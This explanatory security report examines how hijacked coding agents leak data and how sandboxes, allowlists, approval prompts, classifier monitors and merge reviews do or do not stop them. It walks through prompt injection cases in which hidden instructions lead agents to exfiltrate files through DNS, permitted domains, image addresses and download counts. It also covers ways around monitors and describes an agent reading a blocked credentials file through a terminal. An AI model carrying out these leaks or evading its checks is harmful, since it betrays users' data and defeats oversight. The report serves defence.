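Name lookups are the easiest channel to overlook. Before a program connects to a site, it asks the domain name system (DNS) for the site's numeric address, and the request ends up at a server that the domain's owner controls. An attacker who owns a domain can therefore read any data that a program puts into a name under it, even if the program never connects. According to *CVE-2025-55284* (2025) in GitLab's database of security flaws, Claude Code's list of commands that needed no confirmation was too broad, so a hijacked agent could read a file and send its contents over the network without asking. Security researcher Johann Rehberger's post *Claude Code*, on Embrace The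 Red, demonstrates the leak through name lookups. Anthropic fixed the flaw in early June 2025.

Tools for reading the web can also send data, because the agent has to transmit the address of any page it requests. In September 2025, Willison reported a researcher's finding that the search tool in Notion, a note-taking service, accepted full web addresses as queries. A PDF with hidden text could make Notion's agent put a client list into such an address. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an office agent, could email its own user without approval. Those emails could contain images from outside sites, so data left when the user opened the message.

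### How destination allowlists work

A destination allowlist usually works through a proxy outside the sandbox, like the one that checks hostnames for Claude Code. In Claude Code's sandbox, programs that don't use the proxy can't connect. The sandbox also blocks everything except TCP, the protocol behind most web traffic, which rules out ordinary DNS lookups. The proxy looks up a hostname only after confirming that it is on the allowlist.

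By default, the proxy doesn't decrypt traffic, so it can check the host name that the program supplies but not the page, the account or the content. Some hosting services run many sites behind shared addresses, so a program may be able to name a permitted site to the proxy and then request a different one inside the encrypted connection, a trick called domain fronting. Anthropic advises companies that need stronger guarantees to run their own proxy that decrypts and inspects traffic.

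Permission to read from a site also tends to allow sending data to it. If a developer saves a rule that lets Claude Code fetch pages from a documentation site, sandboxed commands can connect to that site and upload data. In the mode that skips permission prompts, commands can reach unlisted hosts too, unless the user or an administrator has turned on a strict setting.

The proxy can also have bugs. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass*, until a fix on 26 November 2025, Claude Code's proxy allowed all outbound traffic under a setting meant to block it. Anthropic later patched another bypass.

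Many vendors also start users off with a long list of allowed domains. GitHub's recommended list for Copilot cloud agent includes package registries for twelve programming languages, several container registries and operating-system repositories, and the firewall always permits the hosts Copilot uses to work with GitHub. Docker's *Policies*, the documentation for its agent sandboxes, describes a "Balanced" setting that permits AI providers, package managers, code hosts and container registries. Codex cloud has a preset called "Common dependencies" for users who turn internet access on. PromptArmor's *Configuring Codex securely across every platform and use case* warns that researchers have demonstrated data theft through domains in that preset. PromptArmor sells security monitoring for AI products, but its warning is plausible given what those domains offer.

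### Everything a permitted domain offers

Data can leak through a permitted domain, as Anthropic learned from an outside report about Claude Cowork. Cowork's virtual machine can contact very few domains, but one of them has to be Anthropic's own API, which Cowork needs to work. That API also stores files in whichever account the key in the request belongs to. An attacker could therefore plant a document containing hidden instructions and the attacker's own key, and Claude would upload the user's files to the attacker's account. The proxy let the files through because their destination was on its list of permitted domains.

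In January 2026, two days after Cowork's release, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrated an attack that stole a loan estimate containing partial social security numbers. No step required the user's approval. The demonstration used Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, but Opus 4.5 also leaked customer records through the same channel in another test.

Rehberger had reported the channel three months earlier, in the tool that runs code for Anthropic's chat product. According to Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, Anthropic closed his report of 25 October 2025 as out of scope within an hour, then acknowledged five days later that this was a mistake. Rehberger suggested letting the sandbox communicate only with the logged-in user's account.

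Anthropic's fix for Cowork, in place by May 2026, is a second proxy inside the virtual machine. It intercepts traffic to the API and forwards only requests that carry the session token issued to that machine, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key. It also blocks headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch outside pages. Anthropic put the proxy in the virtual machine because its servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. However, a program with administrator rights in the virtual machine may be able to interfere with the proxy.

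Anthropic now thinks of an allowlist entry as a "capability grant", because allowing a domain allows every function available through it. For each domain, a company should find out whether strangers can upload there, whether they can see a log of requests, and whether the domain still belongs to the expected owner.

Allowing an agent to reach a package registry can let data leave through uploads. PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist* points out that anyone with a free account can publish on npm, the main registry for JavaScript, so a hijacked agent could publish stolen data as a package. The agent could also push data to GitHub, using a token the attacker supplies for the attacker's own repository.

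Google's Antigravity, a code editor built around agents, restricted its browser tool to listed sites, but the default list at its release in November 2025 included a public service that lets anyone create a web address and see every request sent to it. PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* describes how hidden text in an online integration guide led the agent to send cloud credentials and code to such an address. Antigravity's file reader had refused to open the credentials file, so the agent read it with a terminal command. PromptArmor published without notifying Google first because Google had already listed data theft as a known risk.

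Salesforce's customer-service agent could load images only from trusted domains, but the registration of one of them had lapsed. Researchers from Noma Security registered it and received customers' email addresses. In September 2025, Salesforce corrected its list of trusted domains and added a check on the links its agent produces.

### Images that fetch themselves

When a chat window displays an image, the viewer's browser requests it from a server, so any stolen data in the image's address is sent to that server without a click.

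Legit Security's *Remote Prompt Injection in GitLab Duo Leads to Source Code Theft* describes the simplest version of the leak. GitLab's built-in assistant, Duo, can read whatever its user can read, including private projects. Its chat window displayed HTML from the model's answers, and the standard filter GitLab used to remove dangerous HTML permits image tags. An instruction hidden in a public project led Duo to include an image whose address contained code from a private project. When the user's browser requested the image, it sent that code to the researchers' server. Legit Security reported the flaw on 12 February 2025. By the time it published on 22 May, GitLab had stopped Duo from rendering images and forms that point outside GitLab's own domain.

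GitHub had applied a similar restriction to Copilot Chat in 2024, after a leak caused by what Willison, in *GitHub Copilot Chat*, described as the same vulnerability "we see time and time again". In June 2025, a Legit Security researcher found a way past such a restriction on GitHub's website, where the browser loads images only from GitHub's own domains. Legit Security's *CamoLeak* explains that GitHub displays outside images through its own image proxy, Camo, which accepts only addresses that GitHub has signed. An attacker can't get a new address signed in the middle of an attack, but can collect signed addresses beforehand. Copilot then leaked data through which images it displayed and in what order, and the researcher extracted the description of an unpublished vulnerability from a private project.

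GitHub fixed this no later than 14 August 2025 by turning off all images in Copilot Chat. The leak became public on 8 October, according to *GitHub Copilot Chat Vulnerability Exposes Private Code and Secrets* (2025), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents. GitHub's fix is stronger than GitLab's because a filter that trusts one domain fails if any service on that domain forwards requests elsewhere.

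Antigravity could also leak data through images. Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* traces the problem to Windsurf, the editor whose code Google had licensed. Rehberger had reported the leak to Windsurf in May 2025, and it still worked in Antigravity that November. A second leak, through the tool that reads web pages, also still worked and needed no approval. Google listed the problems publicly and promised fixes. In June 2026, Odson and Morris still got Antigravity to leak a key through an image (*Faking the Pipeline*, 2026). The agent first asked the user for permission to generate a "visual debug token", but didn't show the command or the destination.

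### Leaks through permitted addresses

CamoLeak worked even though the attacker couldn't create any addresses during the attack. Two flaws in Anthropic's products could be exploited in the same way. The fetch tool in the Claude chat product was supposed to open only addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, so that the agent couldn't build an address out of private data. But it also followed links on pages it had already fetched. In July 2026, Willison described how the researcher Ayush Paul used a site full of links to make Claude spell out its user's name, home city and employer through the links it chose to follow. Anthropic stopped the tool from following links on fetched pages.

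The other flaw involved Hugging Face, a site where anyone can publish AI models. Claude Code's fetch tool could read any page there without asking for permission. GitLab's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) explains that Hugging Face counts some of these reads as downloads, so a hijacked agent could encode data in the download counts of an attacker's repositories, and the attacker didn't need to run a server to receive it. Anthropic fixed this in June 2026, in version 2.1.163.

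If the agent can choose among N addresses and an attacker can see which one it requests, each request can leak up to log₂ N bits. With 64 addresses that is 6 bits, about one character of a typical access key. Leaking a 40-character key would take about 40 requests, while a 30-kilobyte source file would take about 40,000 without compression. Restricting an agent to a fixed set of addresses therefore protects a large codebase much better than it protects a short secret such as a password.

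OpenAI lets Codex cloud users restrict the agent to the web methods GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, which request information rather than submit it. This restriction would block the kind of upload used against Cowork, but a GET request can still carry data in its address or through the choice of which address to request.

### What the controls stop

Turning off the network for commands stops direct requests, name lookups and package traffic without relying on anyone to judge a domain correctly. OpenAI makes this the default for Codex on a developer's machine. The setting doesn't cover traffic from outside the command sandbox, such as comments posted by a GitHub tool or images loaded by a chat window. It also prevents the agent from installing a missing package or running a test that contacts a server, though the company using the agent can install known dependencies before the session starts.

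A narrow allowlist stops data from going directly to an attacker's server, but data can still leave through features that the permitted hosts offer to the public. Companies can reduce this risk by replacing public registries with an internal package mirror that accepts no uploads. GitHub's firewall can also limit an entry to one path on a host, which helps when other customers control the rest of the site. GitHub's organisation-wide policy can stop individual repositories from adding their own entries. Companies should use this option because an allowlist tends to grow whenever a build fails.

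An identity-checking proxy, like the one Anthropic built for Cowork, is useful when the company and the attacker can both use the same service. It stops the agent from uploading to an attacker's account, but not from making something public through the company's own account. The proxy also has to decrypt traffic and recognise each service's credentials, so a company would build one only for a few essential services.

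Blocking outside images takes little work, and users lose little. But the block has to apply everywhere the agent's text might end up, as Microsoft's email case shows. That includes private repositories, because when someone views an issue with an outside image, GitHub's proxy fetches the image from its original site. An agent that can write only to a private repository could therefore still send data out in an image's address.

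Secret scanning checks the content of outgoing data. The scan added to GitHub's hosted MCP server in August 2025 stops an access token from being posted in a public comment, unless the user bypasses the warning. It would also catch accidental leaks. It doesn't detect proprietary code, customer lists or descriptions of unpublished vulnerabilities, because they contain nothing for it to match. A scanner may also miss a key that the agent has encoded or split into pieces. GitHub's scan doesn't cover data that leaves by other routes, such as a web request from the command line.

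### Publishing as part of the job

Comments, pull requests and pushes are the hardest channel to close because the company wants the agent to use them. An agent that fixes a publicly reported bug has to publish the fix, usually with an explanation. An allowlist must therefore permit GitHub, and an identity check passes because the agent is using the company's own token. A secret scanner finds nothing because the text is ordinary prose or code. Telling whether a paragraph describes the public library or the private product requires tracking where the agent learned it, which none of these controls do. Data left through this channel in both the GitHub MCP exploit and the *GitLost* leak.

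Text can also become public in places a reviewer might not check, including branch names, commit messages and workflow logs in a public repository. When Copilot's firewall blocks a request, GitHub adds a warning to the pull request that shows the blocked address and the command. This is useful to a maintainer, but if the agent had written private data into the address, the warning could make that data public. A company should test this before relying on the firewall in a public repository.

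Deleting a leaked comment doesn't help much, because GitHub may already have emailed it to everyone following the discussion. Having a person read each item before it goes out is slow, and the reviewer can easily miss a small leak in a long patch. Keeping private data out of any session that can publish is more dependable.

### The company's channels

The table assumes that the agent runs on a fresh machine with a copy of the public library. The company also keeps the GitHub token outside the machine, in a proxy that adds the token to requests and refuses requests that are for other repositories or carry other credentials.

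| Channel | What the company does | State | What can still leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | Permits only GitHub, through the proxy, and an internal package mirror | Narrowed | Anything that the agent can write to the library |
| Name lookups | Gives commands no direct route to the network | Closed | Nothing, unless the sandbox or proxy has a flaw |
| Package installs | Installs dependencies before the session and blocks uploads to the mirror | Narrowed | Package names, if the mirror passes unknown ones to a public registry |
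| Images and links in the agent's window | Displays output as plain text | Closed | Nothing, unless the maintainer opens a suspicious address by hand |
| Web search and browser tools | Turns them off and supplies the documentation itself | Closed | Nothing |
| The agent's service provider | Lets only the harness contact it, with the company's key | Closed | Nothing to outsiders, though the provider sees what the agent reads |
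| Comments and pull requests | Turns on secret scanning | Open | Anything in the session that doesn't look like a secret |
| Pushes to the library | Restricts the agent to one repository | Open | Anything in the session |

The open channels are tolerable here because the session contains little that isn't already public. However, maintainers often discuss unpublished vulnerabilities in private areas of a public project, so the agent's token shouldn't be able to read those areas. If a maintainer later adds the company's private product repository to help with a difficult bug, the agent could publish that code through either open channel.

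## Approving individual commands

A sandbox and a network allowlist limit what every command can reach. The harness can also decide whether to run each command by checking it against a list of rules, asking the user to approve it, or having a second model evaluate it. Claude Code and Codex use all three methods. On a laptop without a sandbox, these checks are almost the only thing keeping a hijacked agent from the developer's credentials.

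### Rules that allow a command by name

A command allowlist matches commands by their text. A developer who is tired of approving the same test command saves a rule that permits it, and the harness then runs any matching command without asking. Claude Code's approval prompt offers to save the rule, which then applies to every later session in that repository.

A rule permits a program, but search tools, test runners and Git all accept options that make them run another program or write a file. Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents*, from October 2025, describes attacks that exploited such options in three popular agents. (RCE stands for remote code execution, or running code on somebody else's machine.) In each case, one hostile prompt led the agent to call a permitted tool with an option the agent's designers had overlooked, and the attacker's program ran without an approval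 prompt. The makers of one agent had already blocked the best-known dangerous options, but Trail of Bits got past the block by using one permitted tool to write a file and another to execute it.

Blocking every option would make the permitted programs useless, and blocking only the dangerous ones requires knowing all the options of every program. Trail of Bits calls an allowlist without a sandbox "fundamentally flawed" and recommends sandboxing first. Where that isn't possible, it suggests giving the agent a dedicated tool for each job, such as searching files. The tool builds the command itself and marks the model's input as plain data, so the program can't treat it as an option.

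Claude Code closes some of these gaps. It splits a chained command and requires permission for each part, and a general rule allowing a file-search program doesn't cover its options for deleting files or running commands. But some tools exist to launch other programs, and a rule allowing one of those tools also allows whatever comes after its name. Deny rules may miss a program when it is started in a different way. Anthropic therefore warns that a deny rule "isn't a security boundary around the program" and refers users to the sandbox.

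In practice, most people don't write careful rules. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line program had written a rule allowing shell commands. It also reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow an interpreter for a language such as Python, which amounts to the same thing because a Python command can do nearly anything. It isn't clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all users, in which case almost everyone who wrote a rule had permitted arbitrary code, or of the people who wrote rules, in which case nearly half had.

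OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that a sizable minority let Codex run any command beginning with "python" outside the sandbox. One configuration file always allowed Codex to start a second copy of itself with its protections off.

### What people do with approval prompts

Users write such rules to avoid approval prompts. In May 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved about 93% of these prompts, and by August the figure was 97%. Most commands an agent proposes are safe, so these rates don't prove carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting a task, compared with 3% of individual requests. The gap suggests that people engage more with a question about the whole job, though the two rates aren't strictly comparable because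 a plan can be wrong in many harmless ways.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

The respondents' judgment of which requests matter is better suited to preventing accidents than theft. Most (76.6%) look harder at requests to write, delete or gain privileges, and nearly all (98.1%) are more willing to grant read-only access, even though theft starts with reading. Most did say they would never grant access to sensitive data, but it isn't always clear from a prompt that a command will access any.

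A user who reads an approval prompt carefully still sees only the command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to the incidents in 105 of 290 reports. In 80 of them the user had approved everything automatically, and in 31 the prompt didn't reveal what the command would do. A request to run a project's set-up script looks routine, but approving it authorises everything in the script. The company's maintainer has the same problem with every request to run the library's tests.

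Adding more approval prompts may reduce safety. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models reviewers who tire and finds that a guard that refers more actions to a person can be less safe than one that refers fewer. This result comes from a calculation that assumes fatigue, not from an experiment on people.

### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic ran an experiment in a purpose-built environment with 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer, but no dangerous command ever ran.

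The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, Anthropic's action classifier, blocked 937, or 89%. It blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and allowed 6 that testers had refused. Both allowed the other 110, so having one of these testers review the commands the classifier allowed would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers refused about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

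The product's vendor paid for the study and used it to justify a new default. The testers had none of their own code or customers at risk, so the 13.6% can't be applied to a developer guarding a production database. They may also have been more careful than usual, since people who know they are being evaluated usually try harder. Anthropic doesn't explain how the vendor chose when to make the swap. If testers who clicked quickly also reached 50 prompts sooner, some of the decline would reflect differences between testers rather than fatigue.

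The post also gives no rate of mistaken blocks for this study, so the classifier's high catch rate could come from blocking nearly everything. That is unlikely, because in an earlier test on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, it blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. A sevenfold difference on identical commands is large enough that most of these objections don't overturn it. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that the classifier is better than constantly asking people for approval, though he remains sceptical about prompt injection.

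Anthropic's figures from real use support the same conclusion, but more weakly. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm, and because users chose their own modes, the two groups may have been doing different work.

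Over a short session, people who approve each action can block more overreach than a model reviewer. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised 18 simulated agent actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. Some approved each action, some left the decision to a model, and some wrote rules in advance. Manual approval blocked 20.1 percentage points more overreach than the rules did, and the model blocked 14.5 points more than the rules, so manual approval was about six points ahead of the model. The tasks were errands such as email and purchases, and 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone.

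The rule-writers mostly chose not to decide in advance, setting 114 of their 140 rules to "ask". Participants in this group approved, at the prompt, 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead.

### How auto mode decides

Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans in August 2026. Anthropic has since extended it to interactive terminal sessions on every plan. For each action, Claude Code works through a fixed order:

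1. It applies the user's rules. A deny rule blocks the action, an ask rule brings up a prompt, and a narrow allow rule lets it run. Auto mode sets aside rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code, such as any Python command.
2. It lets the agent read files, and edit most files in the working folder, without review.
3. It sends nearly everything else, including most shell commands and web requests, to the classifier, which is a separate model.
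4. If the classifier blocks the action, Claude receives a reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In an unattended run there is nobody to ask, so the blocked action doesn't run and Claude continues without it.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or tool results, so that a hijacked agent can't persuade it and text in a hostile issue doesn't reach it directly. If the agent tries to send a credentials file to an unknown site, the classifier can see that the user never asked for this, even though it can't see what prompted the attempt. However, the classifier can't always tell where a detail came from. If the agent deletes a job that the user never named, the classifier may not be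 able to tell whether the agent found the name in a search or made it up. A separate check scans tool results for likely injections and adds a warning before the agent reads them.

The classifier also reads CLAUDE.md, so that a team's conventions guide both it and the agent. Anthropic doesn't let a repository's own settings files configure the classifier, because a malicious repository could then include its own exceptions. But CLAUDE.md is in the repository too, so if a maintainer merges an outsider's harmless-looking line about where to upload test logs, both the classifier and the agent will read it.

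A user can lift some blocks by specifically requesting the action. A request to "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise overwriting a branch's history on the server, but a request to overwrite the history of a named branch does. Other rules are hard denials, which no request or exception can override. Sending code or secrets to an outside destination is a hard denial by default, so a user who wants to do it has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand. Even hard denials depend on the classifier recognising the action, because they are sentences in its instructions. An administrator who wants a block that doesn't depend on a model has to use a deny rule, which can miss alternative spellings of a command.

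The classifier works in two stages to avoid interrupting too often. A fast filter that leans toward blocking checks every action, and only those it flags get a slower review with reasoning. In the test on employees' tool calls, the second stage cut mistaken blocks from 8.5% to 0.4%, but it also let more dangerous actions through. On 52 real cases where Claude went beyond what an employee wanted, the full system missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backward for anyone who carefully reviews every action.

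*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent study, concentrated on that weakness and found a much higher rate. It tested auto mode in April on deliberately ambiguous requests, and auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped. Many of these were file edits, which the classifier doesn't review. Ambiguous requests are the hardest case, so the figure is not an estimate of everyday performance. The unreviewed edits still matter, because an agent can put harmful code in a script and then ask to run it. Anthropic instructs the classifier to look for this by judging what the agent wrote as well as the command that runs it, but that doesn't help with a script somebody else wrote.

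### Judging effects instead of text

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows what reviewers can still miss, using the same build command in two projects. The command deletes temporary files in the first project but deletes the source code and its history in the second, because the projects' build files differ. A reviewer who sees only the command can't tell which will happen.

The Caper system first runs each command in a container with the network disabled. It records which files the command changed, which secrets it read and where it tried to connect, then gives a short report to a model that compares those effects with the user's task. If the model approves, the changes stay. Otherwise, Caper restores the container to its earlier state and gives the agent a reason.

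In a test of 102 tasks in which a tool the agent had good reason to run secretly destroyed files, harm occurred in 7.8% of tasks with Caper and in 35.3% to 94.1% with six existing systems. Caper wrongly blocked 1.0% of a matched set of harmless tasks. Auto mode was one of the six systems, but it used an OpenAI model as its classifier instead of Anthropic's default, so its result is weak evidence of how the shipped product performs.

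The method suits the company's riskiest routine step, running tests that the model may never have read. But it can undo only what happens inside the container, so Caper can't try out a push or a comment, and a test that needs the network will fail during the trial run. A program can also behave well when it detects tracing.

### Review at the sandbox boundary

Codex reviews far fewer actions because commands that stay inside its sandbox run without review. When Codex needs to act outside the sandbox, for example to contact a website or write outside the project, Auto-review sends the request to a second Codex agent instead of the user. In a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which refused seven. Codex found a safer route for four of those and stopped to ask the user about the other three.

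OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation describes a reviewer that gets much more context than Anthropic's. It receives the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls with their output, and it can look up missing details itself. This context helps it work out where a file name came from, but it can also include text written by a stranger, which Anthropic chose to keep from its reviewer. After three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, Codex ends its current turn. A user can override a refusal for one exact action, but the retry still goes through the reviewer.

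On synthetic tests, the reviewer caught 90.3% of the actions in which an agent exceeded its instructions. It caught 99.3% of prompt injections that aimed to run code, steal secrets or upload data. When Trębacz and colleagues included every category of injection, including deletions and tampering, it caught 90.2%. They attribute most of the extra misses to cases too minor to block. Codex's scores can't be compared with Claude Code's, because each company wrote its own tests. OpenAI's own red team found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands, and the company doesn't expect this kind of system to ever provide guarantees.

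The reviewer handles only requests to leave the sandbox, so a wrongly approved command runs with fewer limits or none, possibly with the developer's full access.

### Apollo Research's attacks on auto mode

Anthropic also let Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attack its classifier. Over two weeks, Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and checked which ones auto mode would have allowed. The attacks covered general failures, data theft and threats to safety measures. Apollo gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks with recommendations, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a push would go to a public repository and whether a command would discard unsaved work.

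Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. The classifier caught about half of those it had missed before, and missed about 2% of those it had caught. Across the shared and unseen attacks together, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The combined figure slightly overstates the improvement because Anthropic had studied some of the attacks, so the result on the unseen set is better evidence that the improvement carries over to new attacks. Nobody adjusted the attacks in response to the classifier's refusals, as a patient attacker would.

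Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) lists design problems that more training won't solve. One is whether a monitor should step in when the agent writes a risky change or wait until the agent runs or publishes it. Blocking early stops a lot of harmless work, but blocking late leaves fewer chances to catch the harm. Another is how much context to give the monitor, since more context helps it judge an action but gives an attacker more ways to influence the verdict.

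### One hundred dangerous commands

Suppose an attacker's issue leads the company's agent to propose 100 dangerous commands, one in each of 100 sessions. The table shows how many would run under each check at the measured rates.

| Check | Commands that run | Where the rate comes from |
|---|---|---|
| A rule that allows any Python command | 100, if the agent writes them in Python | How such a rule works |
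| A person, on average | 86 | The testers in Anthropic's study |
| A person who has already answered 50 prompts | 95 | The same study |
| Auto mode | 11 | The same study |
| Auto mode, then a person | 10 | The same study |
| Auto mode | 17 | 52 real cases of Claude exceeding its instructions |
| Auto mode after strengthening | 7 | Apollo Research's synthetic attacks |

The classifier's results vary from 7 to 17 because the commands differ, and an attacker can choose the commands and try more than once. If a hijacked agent tries three different dangerous commands in a session, and the classifier misses each with an independent chance of 11%, at least one gets through in about 30 sessions out of 100 (1 − 0.89³ ≈ 0.295). Misses probably aren't independent, since a classifier that detects one version of an attack will often detect the next, so 30 is closer to an upper estimate. After a third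 consecutive block, the approval prompt returns and a person decides.

A sandbox limits what the 11 commands can do, but not how many of them run. On the maintainer's laptop without a sandbox, a single command can read the cloud credentials and upload them to the attacker's server. On the fresh machine, where an outside proxy holds the library-only token, that command finds no credentials and can't reach the attacker's server. A command that deletes everything destroys only a copy that the company was going to discard. A command that pushes a backdoor to the library still works, because the agent needs to be able to push to do its job. Auto mode permits pushes to the repository's own branches by default, so the company can't count on the classifier to stop it.

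Once the agent is on the disposable machine, the company can turn on auto mode to catch some of the remaining threats. It should remove rules that allow interpreters and turn on the setting that sends every shell command to the classifier, because even a narrow rule can let a dangerous option through unchecked. Sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% at Anthropic, so with the sandbox also on, a maintainer should see few enough requests to read each one.

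If the company runs the agent unattended, it can use a mode in which Claude Code refuses anything that would otherwise prompt for approval. Only commands on the allowlist and a few built-in safe ones then run. If a build fails because this mode refused a command, the company should add a rule for that exact command rather than for all Python commands.

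## Approving pushes and merges

A backdoor that the agent has pushed to a branch still has to get into the version of the library that customers install. Before it does, a person can review the agent's work once, as a finished change. GitHub shows the reviewer a diff, which lists the lines the change adds and removes.

Approving pushes and merges is in some ways a better control than approving commands. The reviewer makes one decision per task, sees the resulting code and not just a command, and can take a day over it because the agent has stopped. Someone other than the person running the agent can do the review. But the review comes after the agent has done its reading and made any network connections.

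### How hosted agents hold back a change

GitHub has built several of these controls into Copilot cloud agent. According to GitHub's *Application card*, the agent can push to only one branch, either the branch of an existing pull request or a new one for the task. It therefore can't push to the default branch, which holds the project's accepted code, and it can't merge. Its pull requests always start as drafts, according to Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks*, and GitHub won't merge a draft until somebody marks it ready.

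According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, if a repository requires approvals, someone other than the developer who assigned the task must approve the pull request. This rule addresses the common practice of merging one's own pull requests. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) found that the same user had both authored and merged 77.51% of merged agent pull requests, compared with 57.63% of merged human ones. But in a repository that requires no approvals, the maintainer who assigned the issue can still merge the result alone.

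GitHub also treats Copilot like an outside contributor. When the agent pushes code, the repository's workflows don't start until a person with write access approves them. Workflows often have credentials that the agent lacks, and code running inside them may be able to use those credentials. Waiting for approval slows testing, so GitHub has let administrators turn the requirement off since March 2026, according to its *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026). GitHub warns that unreviewed code may then gain write access to the repository or reach its secrets.

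GitHub scans the code an agent writes before the agent finishes. CodeQL looks for known kinds of vulnerability, a second tool checks new dependencies against a database of reported flaws, and a third looks for secrets. The agent tries to fix whatever they find. In June 2026 GitHub extended the scans to third-party agents, including Claude and Codex, and turned them on by default (*Security validation for third-party coding agents*). Repository administrators can switch the scans off.

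### What a merge review can't undo

| What a hijacked agent does | What a merge review achieves |
|---|---|
| Adds a backdoor to the library | Keeps it out of the main branch, if the reviewer notices it |
| Changes the README to mislead later agent sessions | Keeps the text out, if the reviewer reads documentation as carefully as code |
| Adds a workflow that exposes the repository's secrets | Helps only if nobody can start the workflow before the review |
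| Sends data to an outside server while working | Nothing |
| Puts private data in a pull request on a public repository | Nothing, because anyone can already read it |

The last row describes the GitHub MCP exploit. The heise online article *Attack via GitHub MCP server* points out that the private details never reached the README that the agent proposed to change, but everyone could see them in the pull request. Refusing to merge it would have kept the details out of the README, but they would already have leaked.

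GitHub lets Copilot's users review the diff and request changes before they create a pull request. This doesn't help much against leaks in a public repository, because the agent's branch is already on GitHub, where anyone can read it. Preventing such leaks requires reviewing the change before the push or having the agent work in a private copy of the repository. Claude Code's auto mode checks the destination before a push or pull request goes out, but it relies on a model to make that judgment.

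### The workflow that outsiders could start

Holding back Copilot's workflow runs protects secrets only if nobody else can start a workflow that Copilot has written. GitHub launched the agent in public preview on 19 May 2025, and two days later adnanthekhan reported that others could start such workflows.

The rewritten issue led Copilot to add a workflow that the attacker had designed. Because Copilot puts its branches in the main repository, the workflow could use the repository's secrets, unlike a workflow from an outsider's fork. GitHub would have held the workflow if Copilot had started it, but the attacker could start it from their own account without a hold. If the maintainer had rejected the diff the next morning, the attacker would already have had the secrets.

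The maintainer did nothing wrong in this scenario. The review protected the main branch as designed, but the harm happened on a branch that everyone assumed was harmless until it was merged.

Within two days of the report, GitHub stopped outsiders' pull requests from triggering workflows on Copilot's branches. In December 2025 it made a broader change, so that workflows of the type used in the attack always run from the default branch. The researcher had reported a second route on 22 May 2025 and found on 2 December that it still worked. He is withholding the details until GitHub fixes it.

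He contrasts Copilot with Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating dependencies. Workflows that Dependabot starts get a read-only token and a separate set of secrets, so a careless approval can do little harm. For Copilot's workflows, GitHub kept full privileges and relied on the approval alone. He also predicted that developers would tire of approving these runs and automate the approval. GitHub's March 2026 setting lets them skip it.

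### How closely people look

Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans and 3% of single commands. Reviewing a merge resembles reviewing a plan, so a merge may get more attention than a command does. But a hijacked agent can put harmful lines inside a fix the user wanted, and the 39% rejection rate doesn't show whether people would spot them.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular GitHub repositories. People had left review comments on 15.9% of them, another 22.6% had comments only from agents, and the rest had no recorded review. Some maintainers will have read the code without commenting, so the share checked by a person is higher than 15.9% by an unknown amount.

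Agents may not be the cause, either. When Duma and colleagues compared agent-written and human-written changes in the same repositories, people had commented on 30.1% of the agents' changes and 30.8% of the human ones. But about a quarter of people's comments on the agents' changes were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a failing test, compared with 1.6% on the human changes. Someone who gives such an instruction counts as taking part, though they may not have judged the code.

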